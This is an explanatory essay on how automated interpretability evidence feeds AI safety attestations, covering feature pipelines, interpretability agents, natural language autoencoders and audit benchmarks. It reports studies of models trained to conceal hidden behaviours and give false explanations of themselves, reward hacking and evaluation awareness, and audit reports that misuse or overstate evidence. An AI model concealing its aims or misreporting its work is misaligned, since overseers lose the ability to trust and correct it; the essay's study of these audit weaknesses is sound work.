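# Accountability for AI safety judgments based on automated interpretability

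## What does it mean to attest that a model is safe?

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, get their behaviour from training rather than from instructions that a programmer writes line by line. Their makers therefore have to find out what a model does after building it. They test it before release and publish a judgment of how risky it is. In most of this testing, testers give the model a task and watch what it does. Some of the evidence now comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers hope that this work will reveal what a model's answers might not, above all an aim that the model conceals.

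Modern networks have too many internal parts for people to study one at a time. Researchers have therefore built automated interpretability pipelines, software that finds internal structures, explains them in words and scores the explanations with little human work. Some systems use an interpretability agent, a language model that chooses and runs the tests and reports its conclusions. Someone may then use the findings to make an attestation, which is a statement that a model meets a stated safety claim, made by a named person or body that others can hold accountable for it. That person or body is the signatory.

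### Four separate acts

Getting from a measurement inside a network to a product on sale involves four acts: reporting a finding, inferring a safety claim from it, attesting to that claim, and deciding to deploy the model. In practice, a single paragraph often combines them. For example, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has a passage on chemical and biological weapons that contains a finding (the model did not improve on several weaknesses of an earlier model), an inference (the company treats it as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones), and a deployment decision (release with the same extra safeguards as two earlier models). The inference and the decision both have "we" as their subject, and the passage names no person.

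A finding describes what an instrument recorded. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic reported that an internal feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched a filesystem for files about how its task would be scored. A bad label or a software bug could make that report wrong, and the way to correct it would be to measure again.

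To infer from measurements that a model is safe, an evaluator needs premises about what the instrument can detect and how closely the tests resemble real use. The evaluator's judgment can also change because of events elsewhere, even if the measurements stay the same. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed its judgment partly to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

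A person who attests that a model is safe becomes answerable for that judgment, which means they must be willing and able to give reasons for it when someone challenges it. Their signature doesn't affect whether the judgment is true. Attestation also requires some precision, since nobody can sensibly vouch for "the model is safe" without specifying the version, the use and the date. The signatory need not have personally inferred that the model is safe, and senior officers often won't have.

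Finally, deployment is a choice in which a company weighs the safety claim against benefits, competitors and available safeguards. It can reasonably release a flawed model behind strong safeguards, or hold back one that passed every test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a process at Anthropic in which one team evaluates, another criticises, a Responsible Scaling Officer receives the result and the chief executive decides.

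### Safety cases, audits and system cards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for instance that a model cannot do some harmful thing. Evidence is an artefact such as a test result, and an argument is the rule that justifies inferring the claim from the evidence. The paper sorts evidence for AI systems into seven families, including "mechanistic" evidence, empirical tests and expert judgment. Interpretability results therefore count as evidence, and they support a claim only when someone supplies an argument connecting them to it.

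An audit is an examination of a model, or of what its developer claims about it. Outside auditors check whether a company's statements and procedures hold up. Researchers also use the word for searching a model for behaviour that its makers hid or overlooked. *AuditBench* (2026) measures how well such searches work on models with hidden behaviours. Its investigator is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers ran 16 times on each target with each set of tools. One of several optional tools used interpretability. It gave the investigator the 50 most active internal features at each position in 50 generic prompts, after another language model had screened out the positions where the features shared no theme.

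A system card is a published document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran on the model, and their results. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) distinguishes system cards, which the company publishes with each release, from risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. In a system card, interpretability usually supports the alignment assessment, the part about whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used several interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

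The risk reports come closer to a safety case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a numbered claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, harmful aims that show up across many situations and that nobody has noticed) is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it. Two use the word "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", and only one of the four rests on the alignment assessment of the models. Together they may well justify "very unlikely" if they are independent enough to reinforce one another, but somebody has to judge whether they are, and measuring activations will not settle that question.

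### How the classical pipeline works

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of one) at every layer of the network. In some of these lists, each number belongs to one neuron. A neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they take to represent something, such as a topic or an intention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes the classical pipeline for explaining features.

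It begins with a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that engineers train to rewrite the activations at one layer as a combination of features. In its standard form the encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

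‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity in f, so that most of its entries are zero for any one token. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each position in f counts as one feature. Engineers decide how many positions f has, so a figure like "a million features" reflects their choice at least as much as a discovery about the model.

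The pipeline then collects passages on which a feature is strongly active and passes them to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of the feature. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for Python code that reads and writes files.

To test the description, a second model, called the simulator, receives it with fresh text but without the real activations. For each token, the simulator predicts how active the feature will be on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) adds little more than that 0 means no activation, 10 means very strong activation, and the output should contain only the numbers. In the original version of the method, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, the software also converts the real activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and sets negative values to zero.

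The score is the Pearson correlation between prediction and reality, which *NeuronScope* (2026) defines over held-out text, meaning text that the explainer never received. If pᵢ is the predicted and aᵢ the actual activation on token i, and p̄ and ā are their averages, then

score = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Take an invented feature with the description "words about deceiving someone", and a text of five tokens.

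| Token | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 |
| faked | 8 | 6 |
| her | 0 | 0 |
| alibi | 2 | 4 |
| again | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 2. The numerator is 4 + 24 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 36. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the predictions and 32 for the actual values, so the denominator is √(48 × 32), or about 39.2, and the score is about 0.92. A score of 1 would mean that the predicted and actual values rise and fall exactly in proportion, and a score of 0 would mean that they have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

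A description can be too broad and still score fairly well. EleutherAI, an AI research group, discusses a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer describes it only as "the word stop", and a ten-token text contains the word twice, once after "don't" and once not. The simulator predicts an activation of 10 both times, but the feature reaches 10 only after "don't", and all other predicted and actual values are zero. The correlation is 0.67, although half of the predicted activations never happened.

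The method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain and simulate the neurons of GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They worked on neurons directly; sparse autoencoders became a standard first stage only later. They covered all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged several limits in its summary of the work. The explanations captured a correlation between text and activity and might do very poorly on unfamiliar text. They did not describe a neuron's effect on the rest of the network. For example, a neuron active on full stops might be preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences. The techniques also needed much more development before they could reveal behaviour like dishonesty.

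The scale still grew quickly. Research had moved far enough from neurons to sparse autoencoder features for a paper to be titled *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

### Agents that choose their own experiments

In the classical pipeline, people fix the procedure in advance and language models complete set steps within it, whereas an interpretability agent decides what to try next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. It was given components of small models, and human researchers had already described the role these components play in a task. In each round the agent analyses the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and requests further experiments, with a reason for each. It can, for example, replace a component's output with the value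 from a different prompt and measure how the model's answer changes. It stops when it returns a final hypothesis with a short summary of the evidence.

Across six tasks, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. The same language model then grouped the components by function, using the written descriptions and evidence but running no new experiments. The final groups are therefore two stages of summary away from the data. The agent's extra autonomy did not consistently improve its answers. A version that received a fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation in one pass did about as well.

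Agents can also choose what to study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that accepts a request in plain language, such as "find safety-relevant features". One sub-agent runs statistical tests for features that are more active on one group of prompts than on others, and a language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. Another sub-agent tests rival explanations of a feature on 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 matched prompts that should not, and revises the weak explanations. The system logs its prompts, metrics and interventions, so a person could in principle retrace an investigation, though the system's users decide whether anyone does.

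### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. A classical pipeline labels 1,000,000 features. An interpretability agent reads the labels and marks 2,000 features as related to deception. The company runs its release tests while software records the model's activations, and the agent reports that none of the 2,000 was active. A named officer then signs a statement that the model shows no sign of hidden aims.

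Parts of this already exist. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an automated pipeline to find features for concepts including deception and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). It sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A pipeline built on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and after further filtering, people reviewed the most concerning clusters by hand. Anthropic also discarded clusters where a feature had fired for ordinary reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing a fictional character who schemes. It presented the results as case studies and as evidence that such monitoring can be useful, which claims much less than the officer's statement does.

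That last detail matters for the hypothetical report. Some deception features ought to fire on harmless text in any large set of tests, so "none was active" must mean something like "none exceeded a chosen threshold, after a program had set aside the activations it classed as innocent". To conclude from this narrow finding that the model has no hidden aims, someone has to assume that the autoencoder captured whatever a hidden aim would look like inside this model, that the labels are right, that none of the other 998,000 features should have been on the list, that the tests were likely to elicit a hidden aim if there was one, and that the version tested is the version on sale.

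The officer's phrase "shows no sign of hidden aims" can mean that the company looked and found no sign of them, which might be true even of a model with many hidden aims. Most readers will take it to mean that the model has none. An attestation needs to make clear which of these claims the officer is making.

These are the people and programs between the activations and the signature, roughly in order:

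| Person or program | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Engineers | choose the layer, the training text and the number of features |
| Sparse autoencoder | turns activations into 1,000,000 feature values per token |
| Explainer (language model) | generates a label for each feature |
| Simulator (language model) and scoring script | produce a score for each label |
| Interpretability agent (language model) | marks 2,000 features as related to deception |
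| Test designers | decide which situations the model faces |
| Monitoring script | compares the 2,000 features with a threshold |
| Filter (language model) | sets aside activations that it classes as harmless |
| Interpretability agent | writes the report |
| Interpretability researchers | read the report and perhaps check a sample |
| Safety team | turns the report into a safety claim |
| Officer | signs |

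Language models fill four of the roles, and one model can fill more than one. Bills and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. The engineers and test designers make their choices before there are any results, and after that no person has to examine anything until the agent's report is finished. Just reading the million labels, at ten seconds each, would take about 2,800 hours. Barez and colleagues propose that software aggregate findings and draft reports while people audit samples along the way, interpret the results and make the decisions. In the hypothetical case, nothing guarantees that people will audit samples, and those who interpret the results start from the agent's report.

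## How can the evidence go wrong before anyone signs?

In the hypothetical case, an early mistake passes through the explanation, investigation and report as ordinary text that looks the same as a correct finding. Researchers have tested each stage separately, mostly in 2026 and mostly on models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Turning activations into sentences

The classical pipeline gives each feature one fixed label. In a newer method, a language model writes a new description of each activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes such a tool, which Anthropic used when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

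A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h at a point where a word would normally enter, together with a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes a few short paragraphs, z. The other copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer that h came from. It reads z without ever receiving h, and tries to compute the original vector. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average squared error

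E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and reward, and a description earns more reward the better the reconstruction it leads to. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

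These formulas contain no term for truth, or even for English. The verbaliser writes English because the researchers first trained it to imitate summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then kept its style from drifting too far. So the verbaliser first learns to guess what the preceding text was about, and afterwards learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor.

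That means the text can include details that the activation doesn't contain. The verbaliser is a complete language model, with general knowledge and a tendency to continue text in a likely way. If an activation holds something like "Korean royal history", the likely continuation includes names of kings and chronicles, whether or not the passage mentioned any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give almost exactly this case, in which the verbaliser's output described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to a particular Korean chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

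Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training creates no pressure to remove such additions, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the vector. They imagine a description stating that an internal state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. An auditor cares about the claim that the model is making a decision, but that claim could be false without lowering the score, provided that its wording leads to roughly the same vector. They argue that an intervention is a better test, in which researchers change the state inside the model and watch whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

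Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some interventions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the verbaliser's description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of the model was fixated on the idea that an English-speaking user was really Russian. The researchers later found faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

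The method made real discoveries in both cases, but the confirmation came from outside the description. Šekrst and Geld point out that such outside confirmation is missing for hidden aims, which are what auditors most want to find. Anyone can check whether a passage names a chronicle, but there is no record of a production model's hidden aims to check a description against.

Tests for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it, fall between these extremes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of the model's transcripts, generated a description at each, and had another language model judge whether the description indicated awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions themselves and agreed with the judge on 97%. They then varied the conditions, for example by comparing tests with ordinary use and making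 test prompts more realistic, and the measure changed as they had predicted. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between conditions. But that state could represent artificial-looking prompts or a familiar benchmark format, and none of the manipulations could distinguish this from a belief about being tested.

The raw rates can also mislead, because a transcript counted as "aware" if the judge flagged even one of its 50 descriptions. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 39% of transcripts with nothing to find. The comparison between conditions is therefore much better evidence than any single percentage.

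### How often are the descriptions false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several nearby positions was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, since training on a score that rewarded truth should have lowered the share of false claims.

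All these checks concern claims about the input text. They don't measure how often the verbaliser is wrong about the model's reasoning, and the original paper says so.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims more directly on a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The audit changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. It used a score adjusted for chance,

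r = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos measures how closely the direction of the reconstructed vector matches that of the original, and floor is the average match between reconstructions and unrelated activations. Suppose the floor is 0.50 and a description that mentions a red door gives a match of 0.920, so that r is 0.84. An editor changes the door to blue, the match falls to 0.915, and r becomes 0.83. The reconstruction barely depended on the colour, so a high score is no evidence that the door was red.

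These numbers are invented, except that 0.84 is also the average score Dingeto found for the real descriptions. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims, ranging from 1.6% under the strictest threshold to 4.2% under the most lenient. The other claims were not necessarily false, since a true claim can also be unnecessary for reconstruction. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In one check, it recovered a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating a good reconstruction score as support for a particular sentence.

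An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started training an autoencoder from deliberately bad guesses that Claude wrote on request, such as a description of a baking recipe as a text about dogs. The researchers call these guesses "implausible" rather than false because nobody knows for certain what the underlying computation is. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training, a language-model judge rated only 0.7% of this autoencoder's claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for one with an ordinary start. According to that paper, the result suggests that rewarding reconstruction does not remove implausible claims, though nobody validated the judge. Even 7.6% is strikingly low, and it may reflect the judge's strictness as much as the quality of the autoencoder's claims.

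Related tools make similar mistakes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared several ways of turning activations into text and found that verbalisers trained to answer questions invented patient names when describing clinical summaries. A different training method made this far less common. Anyone who has the original document can at least catch a wrong name easily.

A verbaliser may also simply be rewriting the text that the model is processing, in which case its description would tell a reader of the transcript nothing new. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports some evidence against this from twelve models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalisers built for the original models, with no further training, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The word appeared nowhere in the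 text, so copying can't explain the result, though a good guesser might have worked it out from the hints.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran the tests closest to an auditor's work in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They first asked Qwen3-8B, another small model, to identify things like a writer's native language or the period of an old book. It usually did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions apparently brought out knowledge the model had but could not report when asked.

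Bazzani and Mossing next tested whether a description could show what caused a model's answer. The model answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a mark showed the right option, then one in which the mark showed a wrong option. When it got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from a description whether the misleading mark had caused the error. The researchers knew the answer because they had also run the question without the mark. Performance on this task stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They also cite an earlier finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several activation-reading techniques were no better than the plain transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious gap for safety work, because a claim about hidden aims is largely a claim about what a model would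 do in different circumstances.

They also reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised claims that it contradicted. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward applies only to claims that someone can check against the text. Descriptions of the model's mathematical reasoning got worse after the first 100 rounds of training, even though the reconstruction score kept rising.

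The errors described so far are unintentional, but explainer models might also mislead deliberately. Dingeto warns against accepting prose unchecked when a model can game it.

### An investigator that already knows the answer

Researchers need cases with known answers to test whether an interpretability agent investigates well, and published studies are the obvious source. Haklay and colleagues took their six tasks from such studies. Each task has a known circuit, a set of components inside a model that together carry out the task. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components. The best-known circuit handles sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary".

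Another language model, GPT-5, judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to one of the experts' descriptions. The agent looked competitive with the experts by this measure, though it rarely matched them perfectly. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, to describe the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results. It listed components by their exact position in the network and described what each one did. It had evidently memorised the published findings, and GPT-5 also showed signs of having done so.

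There was little sign of this in the transcripts. The agent never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terminology, and got some components wrong. In a different task, where the model has to remember which object is in which box, the agent showed no direct recall of the paper but could guess an algorithm much like the published one. Because there are only a few well-studied tasks, each with a few plausible explanations, readers can mistake a good guess for a finding.

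To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results. They shuffled each set of results and blended the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

When α was 0, the agent received the true results, and when α was 1, it received only noise. Its accuracy barely changed until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply. The agent was therefore using the experiments to some extent, since noise would not have affected its accuracy if it had relied only on recall. The steady accuracy up to 0.7 is harder to interpret. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or enough of the original pattern may have remained for the agent to recover it.

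The human answers were not fully reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked the component on 150 ordinary passages, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported what it saw would have lost marks for disagreeing with the researchers' description.

The researchers therefore tried a measure that doesn't depend on published answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable components together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings of the Mary-and-John components in GPT-2 averaged −0.28, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and the experts' grouping scored 0.21. In all five tasks where the researchers used this measure, the agent's average fell between the random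 average and the experts' score, sometimes only slightly below the experts'. Scores varied a lot between runs, and the researchers present the measure as a first attempt.

The agent cannot have memorised a new model's circuits, because no paper on them exists. For an officer deciding whether to release that model, memorisation matters mainly because it can inflate the agent's test scores. A score that came partly from memory would overstate how well the agent analyses circuits it has not read about.

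### When does looking inside help?

An auditor can often learn what a model does by questioning it, so interpretability tools used in a safety argument should add something that questioning alone does not provide. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) tests whether they do by controlling how honestly a model explains itself.

Researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the decision was whether a model would break a safety policy, given ten facts about its situation. A rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging was on, and the estimated risk. Some models learned to give the true rule as their explanation, and some learned to give a false rule based on entirely different facts. The rest were not trained to give explanations.

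The automated auditor received ten decisions by each model. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from them, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90 cases. Different versions also received the model's own explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of these versions, averaged over all scenarios and levels of difficulty. Each figure has a margin of about two points.

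| The auditor received | Model with no training in explanation | Model that explains truthfully | Model that explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When it gave no useful explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved results by roughly 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this measure. Sparse autoencoder features with automatically written labels made no reliable difference, and neither did the other tools that read out what a model represents.

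To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured how far each tool's scores depended on whether a fact played a part in the hidden rule. This accounted for more than half of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but about 2% at most for sparse autoencoder features. The features could show that the model represented the oversight level, but not whether it used that level to decide. A label like "deception" in the hypothetical case has the same ambiguity.

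The paper also puts a mathematical limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The best possible gain in accuracy from adding W satisfies

gain ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W carries about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If a tool only repeats what the auditor could have learned by asking, I is zero and so is the gain. A demonstration in which a tool "finds" a secret therefore proves little unless someone has also tried plain questions with the same budget.

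On the most complex rules in *Pando*, every method compared got only 57% to 61% of predictions right, not much better than guessing. The hidden rules were clean and used named facts, which should have made the tools' job easier. Real audits differ from this test, which used models with two billion parameters and simple rules, and did not let the auditor choose its own questions.

### What is a clean search worth?

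*AuditBench* studies the search for concealed behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used a weaker or a stronger method to train every model not to admit to its behaviour.

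The investigator could chat with the target model and, in some setups, use one extra tool. At the end it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the real one. With chat alone it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tools had a second language model generate many varied prompts for the target, without looking inside it, and the best of them raised the success rate to 58.0%.

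How much the internal tools helped depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger concealment training, the investigator's success rate was 3 to 4 points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

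A useless tool can do harm by taking up the investigator's attention. One tool pushed the target models' activations in a direction meant to make the models more honest. The targets then often admitted to faults they didn't have, the investigator followed these false leads, and the success rate dropped to 22.3%. At other times, a tool found the right clue but the investigator failed to use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was close to the answer. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

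Internal tools also had successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. Chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, and adding sparse autoencoder features raised that to 8, but generating varied prompts revealed it in 15.

These rates can be used to estimate how much a clean report should reassure an officer. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this sort, and the investigator never raises a false alarm. If the investigator detects 35.5% of such behaviours, a clean report lowers the chance to 6.7%. At 58.0% detection, the chance falls to 4.5%. At 22.2%, the average success rate on the hardest group of models, it falls only to 8.0%. A clean report is therefore weak evidence even on these generous assumptions. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour and the investigator always had to make ten guesses,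 so the benchmark does not measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, or give a clean report on a model that has one.

Results may be better in other settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the researchers chose it, and they expect stronger agents to use their tools better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural language autoencoders beat their baselines at explaining why one deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. But narrow training like that in *AuditBench* may leave unusually clear traces, and an aim that emerged gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find.

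### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

After the investigation, a person or a model has to write the report. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, studied this step in a July 2026 experiment. The most important result came from giving a report-writing model evidence from a different case.

The auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, and it worked on policy texts. It was not auditing a model for safety. Yoo selected 60 passages from a collection of AI laws and governance documents. For each passage, the auditor had to identify the policy issues, cite exact words from the passage, cite any other evidence that directly supported a finding, and record its uncertainty. The passage, the instructions and the auditor stayed the same throughout, and only the additional evidence changed. With ten evidence conditions, this produced 600 reports:

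- the passage alone
- surface evidence, meaning selected quotations, notes on the issues and confidence ratings
- sparse autoencoder features with labels, many of which people had revised
- the same kind of features with raw automatic labels
- "logit lens" results, which show the words that a model's intermediate activations point towards
- steering results, which show how the model's output shifts when someone pushes its activations in a chosen direction
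- written guesses about what the activations mean
- a combined package of the labelled features, logit lens results, steering results and written guesses
- a hybrid of surface evidence and the combined package
- a shuffled control

The internal evidence came from Gemma 2 2B, a second small model, as it processed the passages. In the shuffled control, the auditor received a combined package in the usual format, but the internal evidence came from another passage, and nobody told the auditor. For example, a report on a rule about complaints might come with internal evidence about transparency. If the auditor was weighing its evidence, it should have noticed the mismatch and either ignored the internal evidence or raised a warning.

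Reviewers first wrote their own account of each passage without seeing any reports. They then scored, on scales from 1 to 5, 240 reports covering all 60 passages under four of the conditions. Grounding means the report ties its main claims to the passage. Misuse means the report overreads internal evidence, cites too much of it or relies on irrelevant items, so a lower misuse score is better.

| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
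|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 shuffled reports, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, meaning they were largely right about the policy but seriously misused the evidence. Only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak, and only one named an internal tool in its cautionary notes.

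An average misuse score of 5.00 on a five-point scale means that every shuffled report got the worst possible mark, so only the number of reports that stayed correct anyway, 39, could have turned out differently. Those reports could stay correct because the auditor could still read the passage. In one case, the passage covered confidentiality for officials and a complaints procedure in Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. The shuffled report got this partly right, scoring 4 for correctness, but cited evidence about transparency from another case.

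Counting citations would not have exposed the problem. Reports with the proper combined package cited 10.13 pieces of evidence on average, and the shuffled reports cited 9.65. Reports with surface evidence alone cited only 3.87 but were much better grounded. The auditor especially tended to cite readable labels. It cited 93.2% of the available sparse autoencoder entries in the combined package and 95.9% in the shuffled one. It cited only about 3% of the steering entries in the combined package, even though steering comes closer to testing what affects the model's behaviour.

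Yoo separately tested what Gemma 2 2B used when it answered simple questions about these topics. The test copied activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one and measured how far the right answer recovered. It found a modest effect at two layers for questions about whether a rule imposes a duty, but the effect shifted or vanished when the wording changed. It found no effect for questions about who holds authority. Yet the reports cited broad labels such as "transparency" and "accountability" as though these explained how the model read the law.

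Internal evidence had some value in the hybrid reports, which reviewers found more useful than surface evidence alone in 17 cases, less useful in 3 and equally useful in the other 40. But misuse rose in all 60 cases, and a hybrid package contained about 23 items on average, compared with about 3 for surface evidence, so the gain in usefulness may come from the amount of material. Yoo also notes that the study used only one auditor model, relied on written guesses about activations instead of a proper activation reader, and did not separate the effect of noisy tools from the effect of how the package presented them. Reviewers checked their agreement on only 20 of the passages. A larger model might well have noticed the mismatch, but the experiment can't show whether it would have.

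In a safety report, behavioural tests would play the role of the policy passage. A model might behave well in every test, and a report could correctly describe that while citing irrelevant internal evidence. The officer would then believe that two independent kinds of evidence supported the conclusion when only one did. The internal evidence was meant to guard against a model that behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere, which the behavioural evidence would miss.

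### Summaries that claim too much

A report that cites the right evidence can still lose its caveats when someone shortens it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

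The study tested models from 2025 or earlier on scientific papers, so the rates may not carry over to current models that summarise audits. Within the study, however, newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Repeated summarising in an automated pipeline adds to the risk. If each of two successive summaries had a 26% chance of overgeneralising, and the errors were independent, about 45% of final summaries would contain at least one overgeneralisation.

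In the hypothetical case, successive summaries could leave out the threshold, the filtering and the choice of tests, until only "no sign of hidden aims" remained.

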